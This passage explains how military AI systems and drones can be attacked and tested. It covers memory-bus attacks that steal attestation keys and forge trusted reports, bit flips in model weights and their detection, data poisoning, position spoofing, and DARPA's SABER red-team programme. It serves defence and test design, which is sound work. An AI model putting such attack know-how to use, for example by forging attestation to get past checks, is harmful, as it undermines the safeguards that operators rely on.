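WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without altering it. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same scrambled text, so the researchers could build a dictionary of scrambled values and recognise them later. They recovered a processor's secret attestation key by observing this traffic while it signed a report. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap device cost less than $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap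 intrusion* reports that extracting a key took less than 45 minutes. Chuang and colleagues extended the attack to newer DDR5 memory and extracted keys from Intel machines with a fully trusted status. On an AMD server, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

Earlier researchers had thought such equipment far more expensive. Chuang and colleagues cite *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) for a cost of about $170,000.

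Battering RAM both reads memory and interferes with it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that it makes several addresses lead to the same place, so that data written through one address appear at another. AMD had already dealt with a simpler version of this attack. Its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* describes memory modules that report more capacity than they have, which firmware can check for at start-up. The Battering RAM device behaves normally during start-up and redirects addresses only afterwards, so a start-up check does not detect it.

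In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues described in *DDRop* an attack that drops writes to memory, so the memory keeps the old value and the processor reads it as current. They call this the first attack to actively interfere with DDR5 memory.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Listens | Steals an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Reads and writes protected memory |
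| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Listens | Steals SGX and TDX attestation keys, and other keys on AMD |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | Controls protected TDX machines and forges their reports |

All four attacks require physical access to the server and control of its operating system or other privileged software. Getting both is difficult, but KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says maintenance staff could have the necessary access and leave no trace. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery. They say their device takes minutes to install and that the attack then runs entirely in software.

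A stolen attestation key is particularly dangerous because it can be used away from the server it came from. An enemy could use it to sign a false report that an ordinary computer is protected, and a headquarters that trusted the report might send that computer mission files or drone keys.

### The makers' replies and later fixes

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel declined to issue a CVE (the standard public identifier for a security flaw) for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD planned no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

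The weakness doesn't seem fixable in software. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that updates can't remove it, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't update the memory encryption in existing processors. Intel does recommend a stronger integrity mode on some newer Xeon processors to defend against attacks that redirect addresses. DDRop shows the limits of this mode, which De Meulemeester and colleagues say would stop an attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines but not from making a malicious machine of their own pass as a trusted one.

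SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD also consider DDRop outside their threat models. Its effect on AMD's system is more limited than on Intel's TDX. Another physical attack, which could let an intruder run code on AMD's security processor, is also outside AMD's threat model, but AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from 2 December 2025 as an extra layer of defence.

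The remaining remedy is to know where a server is and who guards it. Some users now accept reports only from listed processors in places they consider secure, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a machine endorse that machine. This approach suits a headquarters better than a cloud customer because a headquarters can guard its own server room. It works less well for a server in a command vehicle that the enemy might capture.

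Guards don't help against attacks that need only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how malicious motherboard firmware can silently discard the writes that set up AMD's SEV-SNP protection. The processor then reports a successful start, and the attacker can forge attestation reports. The researchers reported that every attempt succeeded, and AMD issued firmware updates.

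*Mior* (2026) reached a similar result five months later by sending the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret behind one processor generation's attestation keys, also using only software. A headquarters should therefore treat a good attestation report as one piece of evidence about a server and still restrict what that server may do.

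### Checking model weights during a flight

A start-up check can't detect a bit that flips in the model's weights an hour later. The simplest remedy is to hash the weights again at intervals. Hashing the 12 megabytes of weights in a small image classifier takes 24 milliseconds at 500 megabytes a second, so a check every minute uses 0.04 per cent of the computer's time. But a drone running that classifier could mislabel trucks for almost a minute before the next check. A language model with 140 gigabytes of weights would take nearly five minutes to hash at the same speed.

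The program must hash the copy of the weights that the model is using. If that copy is in a graphics card's memory, checking the file on disk would miss a flipped bit on the card.

A less demanding method looks only for the most harmful changes. In 2021, Jingtao Li, Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues proposed RADAR, which divides the weights into groups and stores a two-bit signature for each, computed from the sum of the group's weights. Flipping the first bit of an 8-bit weight changes the sum by 128, which changes the signature. With 512 weights in a group, the signatures for ResNet-18 take up less than 6 kilobytes.

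RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 malicious bit flips in ResNet-18. When a signature didn't match, it set the whole group of weights to zero. This raised accuracy from below 1 per cent to above 69 per cent, close to the undamaged model's 69.8, because zeroing a few groups does far less harm than leaving one huge wrong weight in place. In a computer simulation, the check added less than 1 per cent to the running time.

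Sums can miss changes that cancel out. If one flip turns 5 into −123 and another in the same group turns −100 into 28, the total stays the same. RADAR makes such pairs harder to exploit by spreading neighbouring weights across different groups. An attacker who knows the grouping could still look for them, but would need weak memory bits in the right places. A full hash would catch the change. Both methods need reference values that the attacker can't rewrite, so these should be kept in a protected chip or signed.

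### When the drone is captured

A captor has time and can open the drone's case. The security chip may even help the captor, because an intact drone still starts its genuine software, and the chip then releases the key to the stored maps. Plover's crew can prevent this by loading part of the key just before take-off and keeping it only in working memory, where it is lost soon after the power goes off. The software should also overwrite that part of the key, because memory chips can keep their contents for seconds without power, or for minutes if cooled.

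Erasing an encryption key makes the encrypted files unreadable and is much faster than overwriting the files themselves. Overwriting 64 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes about 11 minutes, while overwriting a 32-byte key is almost instant. Tamper sensors can trigger the erasure when they detect an opened case, a broken wire mesh, or an unusual temperature or voltage. The sensors need their own battery, because otherwise a captor could disable them by removing the drone's main battery.

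The sensors also raise false alarms. If one landing in 500 is hard enough to erase the keys, a fleet of 50 drones that each fly twice a day will lose a set of keys every five days on average. An enemy might also trigger an erasure in flight, as in the earlier example of a drone that destroys itself when false data suggest capture. A sensible design would erase the key to the stored maps first and keep the autopilot working until the drone has landed.

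Chip makers are moving some of these sensors inside the chip package. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker can watch circuits through the back of a chip or disturb them with a laser. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes processors for defence and other uses with a second layer of silicon that covers the back and monitors for attacks. If someone removes or tampers with the layer, the chip won't start. AMD doesn't expect samples until the second half of 2027 and says the design isn't tamper-proof.

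The United States has required this kind of protection since at least 2015, when the Pentagon issued Directive 5200.47E. The directive covers measures against reverse engineering and alteration of important military technology, including in weapons for export, and gives the Air Force the leading role. The detailed technical guidance isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which American drones erase their keys or how well that works. In 2013, Iranian television broadcast what it called footage from the captured RQ-170, but even if the footage was genuine, it came from a drone lost before the directive existed.

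### A faithful record of a wrong position

Hashes and counters can show that recorded data have changed, but not that the data were true when recorded. Suppose a spoofer has slowly shifted Plover's position estimate by 100 metres by the time the drone photographs the trucks. The log stores the wrong coordinates in its hash chain, and they pass every later check because nobody has changed them.

The protected log still helps an investigator, because the spoofer can't later remove the traces of the slow drift without breaking the chain.

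## How militaries test for these attacks and what their rules require

A drone can accurately store a wrong position reading, so testers have to compare its stored data with the true values. In March 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme to test complete military vehicles by attacking them under realistic conditions.

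### SABER's ground vehicle and drone

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says researchers have demonstrated attacks on AI mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. The programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, claims that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks "in operational settings". This claim covers attacks on machine learning and excludes jamming and satellite spoofing, which armies use every day. It fits the published experiments, since even the umbrella tests used small commercial drones.

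SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, which will combine physical tricks, inputs designed to mislead a model, hacking and electronic warfare. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to possible contractors, marks eight points where the team could attack, including the surroundings, the sensors, the feed from the sensors, the database, the model's weights and the live data the model receives in use. Bastian, an Army officer who manages the programme, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work concentrated too much on the model alone.

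The red team may use hacking or jamming to reach the AI, but the attack has to affect the AI itself, so just cutting a drone's radio link would not count. Tampering with the software that runs a model counts, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The programme excludes language models and work on better defences, although the red team will give the vehicles' developers feedback.

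In the first exercise, the red team attacks a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. It plans to corrupt four parts of the vehicle's internal state: its estimate of its own position, its labels for nearby objects, its three-dimensional map and its world model. In the second, the red team attacks a rotary-wing drone on a reconnaissance or strike mission. It uses electronic warfare to remove the human operator's control, then feeds the drone false data.

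The plan gives each exercise nine months, with experiments of at least a week at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team's access to information about its target will range from full to almost none, which should show how much the laboratory results depended on inside knowledge. The programme lasts 24 months and proposals were due on 6 May 2025, so a full run can't end before May 2027.

The drone exercise may not include false satellite positions. Bastian lists GPS among the ground vehicle's sensors, but lists only an ordinary camera and an optional thermal one for the drone. When a possible contractor asked whether the drone would lack GPS, DARPA replied only that the vehicles would have several kinds of sensor.

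### How SABER scores an attack

Bastian gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness, R:

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The programme aims to raise R by 10 per cent above its starting value in the second experiment of each exercise, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

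If the vehicle averages 5 metres per second normally and 2 under attack, P is 0.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and with T and C both at 0.6, R is 1/(0.2 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 2. If the team halves its time and cost, R rises by 43 per cent to 2.86. That is enough to meet the final goal, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Cost belongs in the assessment because a cheaper attack is a greater danger, but a commander would need to see P, T and C separately.

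The choice of performance measure matters more when an attack targets internal state. The main measure for the ground vehicle is its average speed, but a vehicle with a false position may drive at full speed to the wrong hill. P would then be 1, and the attack would look like a failure. Mission success, which is used for the drone, is a better measure, provided the judges check where the drone went rather than rely on its own report.

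For the drone exercise, the presentation lists the mission failure rate as the figure under attack. P would then rise and R would fall as attacks improved, so the formula works only with the success rate under attack. The presentation also treats 1/R as a stand-in for security risk, although 1/R falls as attacks become more effective. These may be slips, and DARPA may have corrected them since.

### A weapon that doesn't know it has left its area

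DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires tests against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures, according to Oktenli's Modern War Institute article.

The directive requires a weapon to stop, or ask its operator, when it can't stay within its limits of time, place and conditions, but the weapon depends on its internal state to detect this. Suppose a loitering munition may attack only inside a certain valley, and a spoofer has shifted its position estimate by 2 kilometres. The munition may be over a village outside the valley while its software calculates that it is inside. The software finds no breach, so the munition doesn't stop or ask. A test of this rule therefore needs to measure the weapon's true position from outside the weapon.

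### What the test manuals name

The Department of Defense's *Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack, must include data poisoning, inputs that deceive the model, and attempts to question it or extract information from it. The manual also gives the example of "cognitive electronic attack", which usually means jamming or deception that adapts to its target.

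The manual defines data poisoning as manipulation of the data used for training, validation or testing. That covers the orange panel in Plover's training pictures but not a false position stored in flight. Other passages address in-flight corruption indirectly by requiring testers to consider attacks on sensing, examine the system in degraded states and support ways to return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. Oktenli argues that the existing rules contain the necessary pieces but don't make it standard to record a weapon's permissions over time.

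The newest of these documents is Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), from the Department of War, the Pentagon's newer name. It took effect on 25 February and covers tests during the development of all the department's systems, including prototypes. Under it, testers are to consider poisoning of a model's parameters (weights) and attacks through the radio spectrum. The manual also covers networks that don't use internet protocols, and cites a handbook for the MIL-STD-1553 aircraft bus as its example.

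Two of the manual's rules would make a test harder to manipulate. Teams independent of the developers must carry out the tests, and they may not leave out a component because they know it will fail. The manual also calls for tests that exploit several weaknesses at once, as an enemy might by jamming a link and spoofing a position together.

Its recovery tests measure whether a system returns to full operation in time for its mission. That isn't quite enough for internal state, because a drone that restarts after an attack with working motors and a working camera would count as fully operational even if its stored home position were false and it would fly to the wrong place.

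The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes closest to describing the whole problem, but it is advice, not a directive. It warns that an enemy can deceive a data link and that there may be no operator present to notice implausible information. It recommends "cognitive instrumentation", or recording a system's sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps behind its decisions. It also recommends giving testers an interface for altering sensor readings and injecting faults while they record this data.

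The guidebook says that such recording costs money, adds complexity and can produce too much data, and that resources for it are lacking. It also recommends a separate safety program that monitors the autonomous software and takes control if something goes wrong. This would help against many faults, but the program needs its own sensors, as does a world model used as a safety checker.

| Document | Force | Corruption of internal state |
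|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Policy for autonomous weapons | Implied by realistic enemy countermeasures |
| Manual 5000.101 | Required procedures, mainly for models trained on labelled examples | Named for training data, implied for stored positions and tracks |
| Manual 5000.103 | Required procedures for all systems | Named for model weights, implied for most other stored data |
| Guidebook of 2025 | Advice | Internal state named as something to record, with altered inputs as a test method |

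Oktenli treated the directive and Manual 5000.101 as current policy in August 2026.

Manual 5000.101 doesn't cover the staff assistant with a poisoned note about the eastern bridge, because it excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. The guidebook doesn't either, because it excludes decision aids that don't act physically. Manual 5000.103 covers every system, including the assistant, but the AI attacks it lists involve training data, weights and altered analysis. A tester would have to add the false note on their own initiative.

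Manual 5000.101 also excludes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Jung and colleagues used to train their obstacle-avoiding drone. A Pentagon tester could therefore have no written procedure for testing the main component of such a drone.

European rules are more general. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. NATO's 2021 principles call for tests of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life, and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Britain's 2022 principles require military AI to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. These principles give testers a reason to examine a system's internal state, but they don't specify what to measure.

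### One test on a recorded flight

A sound test could begin with an ordinary flight. Plover flies its route while a tracking system on the ground, with no connection to the autopilot, records its true position. The testers save every sensor reading, then replay them into the same flight computer on the bench, changing only the satellite positions. Any new error must therefore come from the attack.

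They write the pass criteria before the first replay:

1. While Plover has permission to send a truck's coordinates to artillery, its stored position is never more than 50 metres from the true one.
2. An alarm sounds before the error reaches 50 metres.
3. After an alarm, permission returns only when the satellite signal has been clean for 10 seconds and a camera match has confirmed the position.
4. Replays without an attack produce no more than one alarm in 20 hours of flight.

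The false signal starts at 100 seconds, pushes the position east by 1 metre per second and stops at 200 seconds. These are invented results for a drone that fails:

| Time | True distance east of the route | Stored distance east of the route | Alarm | Permission to send coordinates | Truck labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 0 m | 0 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| 130 s | 0 m | 30 m | No | Yes | Yes |
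| 160 s | 0 m | 60 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| 190 s | 0 m | 90 m | Yes | No | Yes |
| 201 s | 0 m | 0 m | No | Yes | Yes |

At 160 seconds Plover fails the first two criteria, because it can still send coordinates that are 60 metres wrong. At 201 seconds it fails the third, because one second of good data has restored its permission. Without a column for permissions, the last row would look like a complete recovery. This is why Oktenli proposes plotting permissions during an attack.

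Saving six 8-byte values ten times a second produces a record of only about 2 megabytes for Plover's 67-minute flight. The guidebook's warning about too much data applies more to recording everything inside a neural network.

A replay shows when the stored position, alarms and permissions go wrong, but it can't show where the drone would have gone. The recorded drone flew straight, and the recording doesn't change when the deceived software orders a turn. To see the drone's path, testers need a simulator that responds to commands. They also need some flights on a test range, because a replay skips the antenna and the receiver's radio circuits.

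Passing one replay is weak evidence that Plover can withstand an attack. Even if it passes ten replays with randomly varied attacks, its true failure rate against attacks of that kind could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Sixty passes in a row lower that limit to about 5 per cent, and 300 lower it to about 1 per cent. These figures do not hold against an enemy who studies the drone and picks the attack most likely to work. To test against such an adaptive opponent, the red team should see the results and try again.

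### What an accuracy score leaves out

The last column of the table is correct in every row. If the testers had shown the recognition model 1,000 pictures from this flight and counted the correct labels, the attack would not have changed the score. Manual 5000.101 defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions over a particular set of data. The position error isn't in the pictures, so no score of this kind can include it.

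A second difficulty is testing for errors that build up over time. Accuracy tests usually treat each picture separately, so the order of the pictures doesn't matter. But a drifting position, a phantom truck or a swapped track number appears only across a sequence of pictures. A model could therefore label every vehicle correctly while the system followed the wrong one.

Besides accuracy scores, Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires tests of the model inside the complete system, a count of how often the system performs unintended tasks, and a check on whether users notice unexpected behaviour. These could reveal the failure, but only if the testers attack the position estimate and know the true position.

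### Cheap drones that change every month

The strongest practical objection is that nobody can test a cheap drone this way before it becomes obsolete. A SABER exercise lasts nine months, while the Ukrainian officer "Secret" says a change in Russian programming can defeat his jammers overnight. According to the guidebook, adversarial testing also needs staff, equipment and spare vehicles. A unit that buys drones for a few hundred dollars each may reasonably prefer to spend the money on more drones than on testing.

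Replays address much of this objection. Repeating Plover's 67-minute flight 300 times takes 335 hours of computer time, or about 17 hours on 20 flight computers. A manufacturer could run all 300 overnight for each new version of the software and keep range flights for new receivers, antennas or cameras. Manual 5000.101 already tells testers to automate as much as possible. Manual 5000.103 calls for repeated tests after changes and requires cyber tests even for urgent purchases. It does not require a security authorisation or an accredited red team for tests on a closed range.

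Some useful checks need no flights. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team that analysed the control arrangements of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical problems and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The problems included unclear rules for passing control between the software and a person. This was one case, and the analysis concerned safety more than enemy attacks, but the same method could trace the effects of a false stored value.

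The drone's price is also a poor measure of the harm a failure can do. A cheap drone that loses its way and crashes wastes a few hundred dollars, but one that sends artillery the coordinates of a house 60 metres from the truck could kill the people inside. A unit could reasonably skip this test for a drone that only takes pictures and insist on it for one that passes coordinates to guns.

Secrecy is a harder problem. SABER's exercises require a Secret clearance, and DARPA has to approve any publication about the work. There are good reasons for this. For example, an enemy who learned that Plover raises an alarm when the error reaches 50 metres would keep it at 40. But secrecy prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the tests, and it may keep results from the small companies that build many of the drones.

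A partial solution is to publish the method and keep the numbers secret. Manual 5000.101 already reserves some test data that developers never see, so that they can't tune a model to pass. Testers could do the same with attacks. They could tell a manufacturer which criterion its drone failed and how to reproduce the fault, but hold back other attacks for the next version. The contract would have to require the manufacturer to give testers access to the drone's stored estimates and permissions. The GAO's findings on missing cybersecurity requirements suggest that buyers might leave out such a clause.
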